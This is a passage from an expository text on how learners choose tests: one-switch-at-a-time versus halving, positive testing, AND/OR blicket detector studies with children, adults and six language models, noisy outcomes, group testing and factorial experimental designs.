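**Memory and ease of interpretation.** Single tests are easier to keep track of, as conservative focusing was with the cards. Someone who halves has to remember which candidates remain and combine each result with the earlier ones. Coenen and colleagues consider this a likely reason people test one thing at a time, and the children's results fit it. When one switch worked, all 15 of the older children who consistently tested several switches found it, but only two of the six younger ones did. The younger children could apparently make an efficient test but not use the result. The evidence is indirect, though, because none of these experiments deliberately varied memory load.

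People who ignore or disbelieve the instructions about how many switches work may be right to test one switch at a time. This explains the third experiment's results well but the fourth's poorly. In the fourth, people read the number of working switches repeatedly, had to state it correctly before they could begin, and saw it confirmed by every box they solved. Coenen and colleagues allow that a lifetime of using ordinary switches, most of which work, might still outweigh experience with five unusual boxes.

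People may test one thing at a time because teachers told them to. If so, this should become more common as children spend longer at school, but Bramley and colleagues found that it became less common between the ages of 7 and 13. Science lessons could still have shaped the adults' habits, since they had more years of them than the children, but no experiment here compares people with and without such lessons.

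**People may test one switch at a time because other methods would save them too few tests.** The online experiment gives the best evidence for this explanation. As the possible saving grew, the share of people testing one switch at a time fell from 10 of 16 to 4 of 18. But this can't fully explain the behavior, because four people with 20 switches still passed up a saving of about six tests.

These explanations are compatible. Halving takes more thought, and people may make the effort only when the alternative is clearly tedious.

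### A preference for seeing things work

Some people in the switch experiments paid for more tests after they had enough evidence to know the answer. In the online experiment, seven people looking for the one working switch had identified it by elimination, without seeing it turn on the light. Six of them ran at least one more test, compared with only six of the 48 who had seen it work. People looking for the broken switch showed no such wish to see it fail.

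Psychologists call a test *positive* if the learner's current guess predicts success, and they call the habit of choosing such tests the *positive test strategy*. The best-known example comes from Wason's 1960 number-rule game. The experimenter says that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a rule, and the player proposes other triples to find the rule. Many players guess "even numbers rising by two", try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hear that both fit, and confidently announce their guess. But the rule is "any three rising numbers". The table compares three possible tests for a player who considers these two rules equally likely.

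| Triple | "Even numbers rising by two" | "Any rising numbers" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Success | Success | 0 |
| 6-4-2 | Failure | Failure | 0 |
| 1-7-23 | Failure | Success | 1 bit |

Wason took the players' behaviour as a sign that people look for confirmation when they should try to refute their ideas. The table shows that the advice to seek refutation is incomplete, because a player who tests 6-4-2, which the guess excludes, still learns nothing about which of the two rules is right.

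The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha defended the players in 1987, arguing that making a positive test is different from avoiding refutation, because a positive test that fails refutes the guess. Positive tests never fail in Wason's game, but only because the guess lies entirely inside a much broader rule. If the guess is too broad, only positive tests can refute it.

When the guess and the true rule cover the same number of objects, and that number is less than half of all objects, a positive test is more likely than a negative one to expose a mistake. For example, there might be ten colours and ten shapes, with one object for each combination. The rule is "red" and the learner guesses "square". Nine of the ten square objects aren't red, so testing a random square object has a 90% chance of refuting the guess. Only nine of the 90 objects that aren't square are red, so testing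 one of those at random has a 10% chance.

In 2011, Navarro and Perfors extended the defence from refuting a single guess to choosing among many rules. If every rule covers few objects, the learner needs tests that are more likely to succeed, and any object that fits the current guess fits at least one rule that is still possible. Suppose eight failures with the same 100 objects have left only "red", "blue", "circle" and "square". Testing a random red object gains 0.85 bits on average. Testing an object of another colour gains only about a quarter of a bit on average, because most such objects have only features that the learner has already ruled out. Navarro and Perfors think people often face this situation, since most everyday categories cover only a small share of things.

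If this is why people prefer positive tests, they should stop preferring them when the rules cover most objects. Coenen and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Hendrickson, Navarro and Perfors that found this change. In a game like Battleship, people could ask to see either a square with part of a ship or a square of open water. They asked for ships when ships filled little of the board, and for water when ships filled most of it.

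Critics can accept this mathematics and still doubt that it justifies what people do. It shows that positive testing is a good habit in many situations, but the players in Wason's game kept using it where it could never show them that their guesses were wrong. It also doesn't explain why six people paid to watch a switch work when they had already ruled out all the others.

Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2014), in *Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*, looked for the habit in a task that gave people little reason for it. Each of 105 people saw a computer chip with three components and two possible wiring diagrams, and could turn on a component to see which others came on. For example, in one diagram A might turn on B and B turn on C, while in the other A turns on both B and C. Turning on A usually lights up most of the chip under either diagram. Turning on B is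 far more informative, because B can turn on C only in the first diagram.

Most people's choices reflected a mixture of information gain and positive testing, even though both hypotheses were on the screen throughout. Those who leaned more towards information gain were more often right about the wiring, so the preference for positive tests reduced accuracy, though only slightly in this experiment. The researchers calculated that an ideal reasoner who made one positive test per chip would name the right diagram 85% of the time, compared with 92% for one who made the most informative test.

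A further experiment, with 122 new people, made positive tests less effective for half of them. On their first 20 chips, a single positive test would lead an ideal reasoner to the right diagram only 62% of the time, compared with 91% for the most informative test. For the other half, the two methods were almost equally good. Everyone then worked on the same 20 chips from the earlier experiment, and the people whose positive tests had worked badly now chose more informative tests. The people who kept testing switches one at a time through five boxes had no such experience to learn from, because their method had required less than one extra test per box.

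## What if the learner does not know whether the rule is AND or OR?

In the switch experiments, people usually knew that one working switch was enough to turn on the light. But often a learner also has to find out how the causes combine. Someone facing an unfamiliar machine may not know whether one button will start it or two must be pressed together.

Psychologists study this problem with the *blicket detector*, which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. It is a box that lights up when the right objects are on it. "Blicket" is a made-up name for an object that can set off the machine, and blickets can't be identified by their appearance. An OR machine lights up if at least one blicket is on it, while an AND machine needs two together. Each object works like a switch, since it is either on the machine or off it.

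### Four objects and twelve hypotheses

Suppose there are four objects, A, B, C and D, and the learner knows that exactly two are blickets. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, which makes 12 hypotheses. If all are equally likely, the learner starts with 3.585 bits of uncertainty.

| Objects on the machine | OR hypotheses that predict light | AND hypotheses that predict light | Chance of success | Expected gain in bits |
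|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1/4 | 0.811 |
| 2 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3/4 | 0.811 |
| 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0 |

The best first test is therefore a pair, say A and B. If the machine lights up, six hypotheses remain: "A and B", and every OR pair except "C or D". The learner should then remove one object and test A alone, which lights the machine under three of the six. If the machine stays dark, the remaining six are "C or D" and every AND pair except "A and B". The learner should then add an object, say C, which lights the machine under three of the six: "A and C", "B and C" and "C or D".

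Either way, three hypotheses remain after two tests, and one or two more tests identify the right one. Four of the 12 hypotheses take three tests and eight take four, for an average of 3.67, the lowest any strategy can achieve. Because AND and OR are mirror images, the learner can arrange the last tests so that both kinds of rule take the same number of tests on average.

A learner who tests only single objects does very well on an OR machine. Trying A, then B, then C if necessary identifies the rule in 2.83 tests on average. On an AND machine, all three tests fail. This proves that the rule is AND, because any three objects include a blicket, which would have lit up an OR machine. But all six pairs are still possible, and testing another object alone cannot narrow them down. The learner then has to test combinations, which takes another 2.67 tests on average. That brings the total to 5.67,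 exactly twice the figure for OR.

Jiang and Lucas (2024) make the same point in *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* with a light that needs two good batteries. The light never turns on with only one battery, so testing batteries one at a time can't show which are good. Someone who didn't know how many were good might even conclude that none were.

Still, a learner who strongly expects an OR rule is better off starting with a single object. If the learner gives OR a probability of 0.9, testing one object yields 0.993 bits and testing a pair yields 0.784. The two tests are equally good when the probability of OR is 5/7, or about 0.71.

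### Beliefs carried over from earlier machines

This kind of expectation can come from experience with other machines. Psychologists call it an *overhypothesis*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for a belief about which kinds of hypothesis are likely to be true. A learner who has met several AND machines can reasonably expect the next one to be an AND machine too, even with untested objects.

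*When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) compared how 4- and 5-year-olds and university students form such expectations. In the main experiment, each person watched an experimenter test two sets of three blocks, singly and in pairs. Some people saw results that fitted only an AND rule, and others saw results that fitted an OR rule. The experimenter then brought out three new blocks, D, E and F. D failed alone three times and E failed alone once, but the machine lit up whenever D and F were on it together. Nobody saw F alone. Only F is a blicket if the rule is OR, but D and F both are if it is AND, so whether a person calls D a blicket shows which rule they have in mind.

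A simple calculation shows how two people can see the same evidence and disagree about D. Suppose they use Laplace's rule of succession, by which someone who has met $k$ AND machines among $n$ expects the next to be an AND machine with probability

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

After seeing two AND machines, a newcomer gives a probability of 3/4 that the next machine is also an AND machine. Someone who had seen 18 OR machines before those two gives it 3/22, or 14%. If half of all blocks are blickets, the results with D, E and F are twice as likely under AND as under OR. The newcomer is then 86% sure that D is a blicket, and the other person is 24% sure. The numbers of machines are invented, but both people have reasoned correctly from what they have seen.

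The children behaved more like the newcomer. After AND training, 92% of them called D a blicket, compared with 25% of the adults. When the experimenter asked which blocks would start the machine, 21 of 25 children chose more than one, while 18 of 28 adults chose a single block. After OR training, no child chose more than one. The adults' choices make it unlikely that they had worked out the AND rule but used the word "blicket" more strictly.

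Adults showed the same preference in another experiment, which didn't involve a machine. After training that supported an AND rule, 27 students had to decide which flowers made a toy bear sneeze. None picked the flower that corresponded to D.

In *Causal Learning Across Culture and Socioeconomic Status*, Wente, Kimura and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with children and university students in Peru, and with American preschoolers from low-income and better-off families. The table shows the share of each group that called D a blicket.

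| Group | After AND training | After OR training |
|---|---|---|
| American children, Lucas and colleagues | 92% | 32% |
| American adults, Lucas and colleagues | 25% | 11% |
| Peruvian children | 87% | 27% |
| Peruvian adults | 10% | 11% |
| American children, better-off families | 80% | 17% |
| American children, low-income families | 73% | 47% |

The difference between children and adults isn't limited to the United States. The evidence is weaker for the low-income American children, who called E a blicket almost as often as D after AND training (63% against 73%). Some of them may simply have been saying yes. But they also chose several blocks to start the machine more often after AND training than after OR training, which a habit of saying yes would not explain. There is no such check for the Peruvian children. Spanish has separate singular and plural words for "which", so Wente and colleagues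 had to reword the question about starting the machine, which made the answers too hard to compare with the American ones.

To explain the age difference, Lucas and colleagues used a model in which the chance that the machine lights up depends on the number of blickets on it, $n$:

$$P(\text{light} \mid n) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g(n-b)}}$$

The value of $b$ sets roughly how many blickets the machine needs, and $g$ sets how reliable it is. The adults' answers fitted a narrow range of expectations about $b$ (mean 0.2, variance 0.05), under which one blicket is nearly always enough. The children's answers fitted a much wider range (mean 1.2, variance 1.9). So children may be quicker to accept an AND rule because they have less experience to overcome. But Lucas and colleagues admit that their results fit equally well with the explanation that children are more willing to jump to a new idea.

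Experience alone would probably produce a gradual change with age. *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history* (Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues, 2017) tested the ages in between and found something closer to two drops, one after age 4 and one after age 11. The share who called D a blicket after AND training was 92% at age 4, 56% at 6 to 7, 60% at 9 to 11, 28% at 12 to 14 and 25% among adults.

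Whether the children were better learners depends on the machines they meet next. If most machines need only one cause, the adults' habit will usually lead to the right answer sooner.

### When learners choose their own tests

The experimenter chose the tests in all of the experiments above. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), 85 children aged 4 to 5 instead explored an on-screen detector for as long as they liked. Two of the three objects were blickets. Some children had first watched a video of one AND machine and one OR machine, while others had seen results that could fit many rules.

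Knowing that the rule could be AND or OR made the children's exploration much more useful. Of those who had seen both kinds of machine, 71% produced enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of the others. The children took about twice as long to light an AND machine for the first time, but they made about 12 tests in total with either kind.

Many of these tests would not have helped someone choosing only between AND and OR. About two-thirds of the children put the same objects on the machine in a different order, and 18% tried it with nothing on it. Kosoy and colleagues think the children were considering possibilities that the researchers had left out, such as the order mattering or the machine working only some of the time. A child who had never seen the machine before had no reason to rule these out.

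The ideal learners that Kosoy and colleagues simulated needed only 3.5 to 4 tests on average, and took longer when the rule was AND. The researchers attribute this difference to their list of hypotheses, which contained seven OR rules and four AND rules because the number of blickets could vary. With this list, testing each of the three objects alone identifies any OR rule. If all three tests fail, four AND rules remain and the learner needs two more tests.

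Adults can also learn AND rules from their own tests. In *Exploring Causal Overhypotheses in Active Learning*, Jiang and Lucas (2021) gave 212 adults a series of detectors and 45 seconds to experiment with each. The last detector came with nine blocks, including four blickets, and nobody could try all 512 combinations in that time. People identified the blickets more accurately if the earlier detectors had followed the same kind of rule as the last one. Those who had trained on AND detectors also put more blocks on the last detector in their first test.

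### Exploring, watching and proposing

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked whether adults have trouble with AND rules because earlier experiments made them watch tests rather than run their own. They recruited 306 adults for an online task with a detector and four objects, only some of which mattered. A third of the adults explored freely and decided when to stop. Each person in the second group watched one explorer's tests and results. People in the last group proposed tests but saw the results of an explorer's tests instead of their own.

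Half of each group had an AND machine, and the other half had an OR machine. Afterwards, everyone tried to pick out the nexioms, and only the exact set counted as correct. They then read descriptions of the two rules and chose one. The table gives the results for the AND machine.

| What people did | Identified the nexioms | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explored | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Watched an explorer | 0.45 | 0.69 |
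| Proposed tests, saw an explorer's results | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Everyone generally did better on the OR machine, and the explorers still did best.

The watchers saw the same evidence as the explorers, so better information can't explain the gap between 0.69 and 0.45. Samiei and colleagues argue that people learn more from tests that address the hypotheses they have in mind. This is plausible, but the explorers may also have paid closer attention.

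It is less clear that watching explains why adults did so badly in the older experiments. Even 69% of the watchers chose the AND rule, while only 25% of adults in the 2014 experiment called D a blicket. The watchers had seen much fuller evidence, and the researchers had offered them the AND rule as one of two options. Either difference could have helped them a great deal.

The proposers did little better than chance, which would give the exact set one time in 16 and the right rule half the time. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning tests isn't enough and that learners need to see the results of the tests they choose. But this condition may also have harmed learning, because anyone who linked a result to the test they had just proposed was learning from false evidence whenever the explorer had tested something else.

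### Why did the AND machine take more tests?

Explorers made 9.6 tests on average with an AND machine and 6.4 with an OR machine. Putting all four objects on the machine always lights it, so the difference can't be due to a shortage of successes, which is what makes conjunctions of colours and shapes slow to find.

Samiei and colleagues offer a different explanation. If A alone lights an OR machine, the learner knows at once that A matters. But if A and B together light an AND machine, the learner still can't tell whether A was enough, B was enough, or both were necessary.

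In the example with 12 hypotheses, this comparison is correct. A success with A alone leaves three hypotheses, while a success with A and B leaves six. But the comparison leaves out what the learner can learn from failures. If A, B and C together fail to light the machine, the rule must be AND, and D must be one of the blickets. That also leaves three hypotheses, so this failure is as informative as the success with A alone.

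The participants didn't know how many nexioms there were, so Samiei and colleagues counted 32 hypotheses: 16 possible sets of nexioms under each of the two rules. The symmetry still holds, and a pair is still the best first test. Three results can prove that the rule is "A or B" if A works alone, B works alone, and C and D fail together. Three can also prove that it is "A and B" if A and B work when tested together, everything except A fails, and everything except B fails.

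An ideal learner who thought AND and OR equally likely would therefore not need more tests for AND. The extra tests are better explained by which tests people try first. Samiei and colleagues report that the average explorer began with single objects and gradually moved to pairs. We would expect this from adults who assume that one cause is enough. In the smaller example, testing single objects first makes an AND rule take twice as many tests as an OR rule. People may also find it harder to draw conclusions from failures, and this experiment can't rule that out.

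Some explorers seem to have failed partly because they stopped testing too soon. The 34 who got both the nexioms and the AND rule right made 11.2 tests on average. The overall average was 9.6, so the other 17 must have averaged only about six, roughly as many as people made with an OR machine. However, some of them may have stopped early because they were less interested in the task.

### Six language models with the same machine

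Samiei and colleagues also ran six language models on the task. Each model chose its own tests in 24 games with an AND machine and 24 with an OR machine. The table shows how often the models and the human explorers got both the rule and the nexioms right, and how many tests they used in the AND games they solved.

| Learner | AND machine solved | OR machine solved | Tests when AND solved |
|---|---|---|---|
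| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% | 10.4 |
| Adult explorers | 67% | 94% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% | 12.0 |

Every model did worse with the AND machine than with the OR machine, and for most models the gap was wider than for people. DeepSeek Reasoner solved every OR game but only a third of the AND games. When the models misidentified the nexioms, they were usually wrong about just one object, whereas people's mistakes were more varied.

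GPT-5 solved the AND machine considerably more often than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models still fall short of the "top" human explorers, but they selected those people for getting everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. Comparing the number of tests is fairer, and the six top explorers needed 8.5 on average to solve the AND machine, about two fewer than GPT-5.

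The models' percentages are less certain than they would be from 24 independent games. Each model played only six different pairs of nexioms, four times each, at the setting that makes its answers vary least, so some of the games may have been close to repeats.

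## What changes when the outcomes are noisy?

Some of the children who explored Kosoy and colleagues' detector may have suspected that it worked only some of the time. Many real tests are unreliable in this way. A blood test can miss an infection, and pests can spoil a crop whatever fertiliser the farmer used. One result that contradicts a rule then makes the rule less probable but can't eliminate it.

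### Updating on results that may be wrong

Suppose each result has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether or not the object satisfies the rule. An object that satisfies the rule then brings a reward nine times out of ten, and any other object does so one time in ten. The likelihoods in Bayes' rule are now 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0.

In Game 1, with its six single-feature rules, a reward for the red square left only "red" and "square" when outcomes were reliable. With noisy outcomes, the probability of each rises from 1/6 to 41%, and the other four rules share the remaining 18%. Each result multiplies by nine the odds of a rule that predicted it against one that didn't. If the red circle then brings a reward, "red" becomes nine times as probable as "square", but if the red circle fails on the next try, the two become equally probable again.

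The expected information gain is still the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the rule. Without noise, the second part was zero. If a share $\varepsilon$ of results is wrong and $p$ is the chance that the object satisfies the rule, then

$$\mathrm{EIG} = H\big(p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon\big) - H(\varepsilon)$$

An even split is still best, but with 10% errors it gains only 1 − 0.469, or 0.531 bits.

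| Share of wrong results | Gain from an even split, in bits | Tests needed per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.919 | 1.09 |
| 5% | 0.714 | 1.40 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 1.88 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 3.60 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 8.42 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

So even in the best case, where every test splits the probability evenly, one wrong result in ten nearly doubles the number of tests. The increase can be larger in small problems. When two rules are left, a learner with noiseless results needs one more test. If 10% of results are wrong, a learner who wants to be at least 98% sure has to keep testing until one rule has predicted two more results correctly than the other, which takes 2.44 tests on average.

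### When to repeat a test

Repeating a test is pointless if results are never wrong. With noise it gains something, though often less than a new test would.

Suppose a learner knows that an object with 20 attributes satisfies the rule and that exactly one attribute matters. The learner changes attributes 1 to 10, and the reward disappears. If 10% of outcomes are wrong, there is now a 90% chance that the attribute that matters is among those ten. Repeating the test would provide 0.211 bits of information on average. Changing five attributes from each group of ten would provide 0.531 bits, because the attribute that matters is equally likely to be among the changed attributes or the unchanged ones.

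The obvious alternative is to halve the candidates as usual but repeat each test until two results agree. This takes about 9.6 tests on average and still gives the wrong attribute about 12% of the time. Any method needs at least 8.1 tests on average to identify the right attribute with near certainty, because doing so requires 4.32 bits of information and each test provides at most 0.531 bits.

Repeating the same test becomes the best choice near the end of such a search. Once a single attribute has more than half of the probability, changing it alone splits the probability at least as evenly as changing any group. The learner should then keep changing only that attribute until its probability is high enough to stop or falls below one half.

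Repeating tests matters much earlier when the learner is looking for a conjunction, because most rewards are then false. In the game with three attributes of ten values each and a rule that requires a pair of features, a random object has a 1 in 100 chance of satisfying the rule, so in 100 random tests the learner can expect about one genuine reward and ten false ones. The table shows what to do if the first object brings a reward.

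| Rewards from this object, with no failures | Chance that it satisfies the rule | Gain from repeating it | Gain from changing one attribute | Gain from an entirely new object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.181 | 0.081 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.526 | 0.297 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 88% | 0.244 | 0.451 | 0.003 |

The learner should try the same object again after the first and second rewards. After the third, changing one attribute becomes more informative than repeating the test. Noise therefore adds a step between the search and isolation phases to check that the success was real.

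### Groups of attributes with noisy results

In noiseless group testing, one kept reward clears a whole group of attributes. Hintze, Krieg and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Linear Group Testing*, worked out how many tests a learner needs when results can be wrong. Each of $n$ attributes is relevant with a fixed probability $\alpha$, and the learner wants to classify all of them correctly. If errors are equally common in both directions, a learner who adapts to earlier results needs about

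$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}\; n\ln n$$

tests when $n$ is very large. The factor $\ln n$ arises because a fixed number of tests per attribute always leaves some chance of a mistake, and with enough attributes a mistake somewhere becomes almost certain. The factor $\alpha$ shows that nearly all the tests go to the relevant attributes.

Attributes that look irrelevant are easier to check than those that look relevant. Several of them can share a test, since changing them together should leave the reward in place. An attribute that looks relevant needs its own tests, because changing a group that contains it will usually lose the reward whether or not the others matter. Hintze and colleagues propose a procedure that first sorts the attributes with a few individual tests. It then tests each likely relevant attribute many times alone, and tests the rest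 in groups to find the few relevant ones that the sorting missed.

If 10% of attributes are relevant and 10% of results are wrong, Hintze and colleagues' formulas give $0.057\,n\ln n$ tests for an adaptive learner and $0.588\,n\ln n$, about ten times as many, for one that chooses every test in advance. They also found that an adaptive learner can need fewer tests than a non-adaptive one even when the adaptive learner's results are wrong ten times as often.

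Noise also reverses the earlier result about plans fixed in advance. Without noise, no such plan can reliably beat testing every attribute separately. With 10% noise and 10% of attributes relevant, testing attributes in groups of nine takes less than a third as many tests as repeated individual testing. Because of the noise, a learner has to test each attribute many times, so it no longer matters much if another relevant attribute obscures its effect in some of those tests.

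These formulas apply only to very long lists. For 1,000 attributes, the adaptive formula gives 393 tests, but the learner needs 469 bits of information and gains at most 0.531 bits per test, so even getting close to certainty takes at least about 883 tests. The $n\ln n$ term exceeds this simpler limit only above about five million attributes.

The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose the reward fails to appear in half of the tests where it should, and appears in 1% of the tests where it shouldn't. An adaptive learner isolating a conjunction then needs about 2.5 times as many tests as it would with the two error rates swapped. The learner identifies an attribute as relevant when changing it makes the reward disappear, which is weak evidence if the reward often disappears by chance.

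### The case against changing one thing at a time

Statisticians have long advised experimenters to vary several attributes together when results are noisy. The argument began at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station, whose director, Sir John Russell, wrote in 1926 that an experimenter should ask only one question at a time. Ronald Fisher, a statistician Russell had hired, replied that year in *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926) that this view was mistaken. He recommended "complex experiments", now known as *factorial designs*, and developed the case in his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*. Speed (1990) writes in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* that Fisher could not yet point to one successful experiment that followed all his principles, but that his view has clearly won in most applied sciences.

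In a full factorial design, the experimenter tries every combination of values equally often. Suppose there are $n$ attributes with two values each and $N$ runs, and each measured result contains a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The average effect of an attribute is the mean result with one value minus the mean result with the other. Each mean uses half of the runs, so the variance of the estimate is

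$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

An experimenter who changes one attribute at a time has to divide the runs among the reference object and $n$ changed objects. With equal repetition, each gets $N/(n+1)$ runs, and the variance of each comparison is

$$\frac{2(n+1)\sigma^2}{N}$$

The factorial design is more efficient because it uses every run to estimate the effect of every attribute. With single changes, a run with a new colour doesn't help estimate the effect of shape. With $n$ attributes, the variance of a single-change estimate is $(n+1)/2$ times that of a factorial estimate, so the factorial design is twice as efficient with three attributes and four times as efficient with seven. Repeating the reference object more often than the others improves the single-change estimates slightly, but with seven attributes it reduces the ratio only from 4 to 3.3.

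Czitrom (1999), in *One-Factor-at-a-Time Versus Designed Experiments*, likewise argues that varying factors together is more efficient whenever there are two or more to study. This argument depends on noise, because if $\sigma$ is zero, both variances are zero and neither design is more precise.

A factorial design can also reveal an *interaction*, where the effect of one attribute depends on the value of another. An AND rule is an extreme case, because colour has no effect unless the shape is right. Walker (1938), in *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments*, adds that a conclusion is safer to generalise if it was reached while other conditions varied. Changing one attribute of a reference object shows only what happens near that object.

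The statistician Jerzy Neyman objected that factorial experiments estimate interactions imprecisely. VSNi's *The rule of three* recounts that Frank Yates, a colleague of Fisher, responded by adding a factor of 1/2 to the definition of an interaction, which reduced its standard error. This did not fully answer the objection, because it also halved the interaction itself.

Testing every combination, called a *full factorial*, can also take too many runs. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lec 18* (2008), the engineer Daniel Frey remarks that researchers rarely run full factorials with more than seven attributes, and seven already require 128 runs. Experimenters therefore often use *fractional factorial designs*, which test only some of the combinations. With one popular design, a type of *orthogonal array*, they can study seven attributes in eight runs.

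With only eight runs, some rules can't be told apart. Suppose a reward requires both F and G to be "high". In the version of the array on Frey's slides, exactly two runs succeed, and in both of them F and G are high and A is low. The results therefore fit "F high and G high", "F high and A low", and "G high and A low" equally well. A also appears to have as large an effect as F and G, although it has none. Repeating the eight runs would remove the noise but not this ambiguity.

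### How well do averages reveal a conjunction?

The efficiency argument compares how precisely the two designs estimate an effect, but when the rule is a conjunction, the size of the effect also differs between them. Suppose the rule requires $k$ features, and an object gives a result of 1 if it has them all and 0 otherwise, apart from random error. Changing one required feature of an object that has them all lowers the result from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. In a full factorial design with two values per attribute, only a fraction $2^{-(k-1)}$ of the objects with a given required feature also have all the others, and objects without that feature never succeed. The feature's average effect is therefore $2^{-(k-1)}$.

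The table compares the two plans for seven attributes and 128 runs, with $\sigma = 1$. It is an original calculation from the two variance formulas, not a published result. The squared signal-to-noise ratio is the squared effect divided by the variance of its estimate.

| Features the rule requires | Average effect, factorial | Squared signal-to-noise ratio, factorial | Squared signal-to-noise ratio, single changes |
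|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 8 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 8 |

The factorial design is four times as good as single changes for a rule with one feature, equally good for a rule with two, and a quarter as good for a rule with three. In general, for a conjunction of $k$ features out of $n$ attributes, single changes do better when $4^k > 2(n+1)$. Their relative performance improves as the conjunction gets longer and worsens as the number of attributes grows.

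The comparison favors single changes in one respect, because it assumes the learner starts with a genuine success and doesn't count the tests needed to find it. The factorial design needs no search, since 16 of its 128 runs satisfy a rule with three features.

It also understates the value of the factorial data because it uses only the average effect of each attribute. A conjunction of three features produces seven effects of equal size: three for single attributes, three for pairs, and one for all three together. A full Bayesian analysis would use all of these by comparing what each rule predicts for every run. Under either plan, 16 runs help distinguish the true rule from the same rule with one feature missing. If the rival rule instead requires one extra feature, 8 runs are informative in the factorial design and 16 among the single changes. When the rival rules are this close, the factorial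 design's disadvantage is therefore a factor of two or less, rather than four.

### A defence of single changes

Some statisticians have long seen a use for changing one thing at a time. Frey (2008), in *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems*, quotes Milton Friedman and L. J. Savage, who complained in 1947 that factorial designs use runs on combinations that may be of no interest. They wanted experimenters to adjust their plans after each result. In 1973, Cuthbert Daniel argued that scientists who change one thing at a time can react quickly to each result, but that this works only if the effects are at least three or four times the random error.

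Nobody had tested such conditions systematically until 2003, when Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer compared the methods on real engineering data in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*. They wanted to find settings that improve a product, whether or not they learned why those settings work. In their adaptive method, the engineer changes one setting, keeps the change if the result is the best so far, and otherwise reverses it before changing the next setting. One pass through $n$ two-valued settings takes $n+1$ runs.

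Frey and colleagues collected 27 published full factorial experiments, on subjects from welding to light bulbs, which measured 66 different outcomes. Because these experiments covered every combination of settings, a computer could look up the results each method would have found. The researchers added random error of different strengths and gave both methods the same number of runs. The table shows the average share of the possible improvement that each method achieved, with the adaptive method listed first and the orthogonal array second. Error strength is the size of the random error relative to the variation that the settings cause.

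| Share of variation due to interactions | Outcomes | No error | Error strength 0.5 | Error strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 19 | 100 / 99 | 89 / 92 | 69 / 75 |
| 10% to 25% | 16 | 96 / 90 | 83 / 84 | 64 / 70 |
| 25% to 50% | 10 | 86 / 67 | 72 / 64 | 56 / 50 |
| Over 50% | 21 | 80 / 39 | 70 / 35 | 59 / 35 |

Frey and colleagues conclude that the adaptive method tends to do better if the error strength is below a quarter or if interactions cause more than a quarter of the variation. The second condition matters much more. When interactions dominate, the adaptive method achieves about twice the improvement of the alternative if there is no error, and it keeps a large lead even when the error is strong. Low error gives it an advantage of only a percentage point or so when interactions are weak.

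One of their examples shows why. Engineers were spraying a ceramic coating onto metal with repeated small explosions and wanted to minimize pores in the coating. Averaged over all the combinations, two explosions a second gave better coatings than four. But at the best values of the other three settings, switching from two to four a second reduced porosity from 2.13% to 1.02%. The orthogonal array method uses averages to select settings, so it led to two a second and never to the best combination. The adaptive method led to the best combination in some orders of testing. Without error, it achieved 90% of the possible improvement on average, compared with 75% for the array. When error was as large as the real variation, the adaptive method's figure fell to 52%, while the array's fell only slightly.

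In 2006, Frey and Hungjen Wang supported these results with a mathematical model. The result in their model is the sum of each setting's own effect, an interaction for every pair of settings, and random error. The effects and interactions are drawn from normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_{ME}$ and $\sigma_{INT}$, and the error has standard deviation $\sigma_\varepsilon$. As Frey presents it, the chance that the first step moves a setting in the direction that is better on average is

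$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arcsin\frac{\sigma_{ME}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{ME}^2 + (n-1)\sigma_{INT}^2 + \tfrac12\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

With seven settings and error as large as a typical main effect, this chance is 80% if there are no interactions and 70% if a typical interaction is half as large as a typical main effect. The drop matters less than it seems because a change that makes the result worse on average can still improve it in a particular case by exploiting an interaction. Frey and Wang proved that the method tends to exploit interactions between pairs of settings, especially large ones, even though the engineer never finds out which settings interact. Frey estimates that the method achieves about 80% of the possible improvement overall.

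The adaptive method also has a practical advantage when experiments are cut short. Frey reports that a maker of farm equipment failed to finish more than half of its planned experiments, sometimes because the engineers had already found a good enough solution. An unfinished factorial design loses its balance, but the adaptive method always has a best combination so far and makes most of its improvement in the first half of the runs.

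### How far the defence reaches

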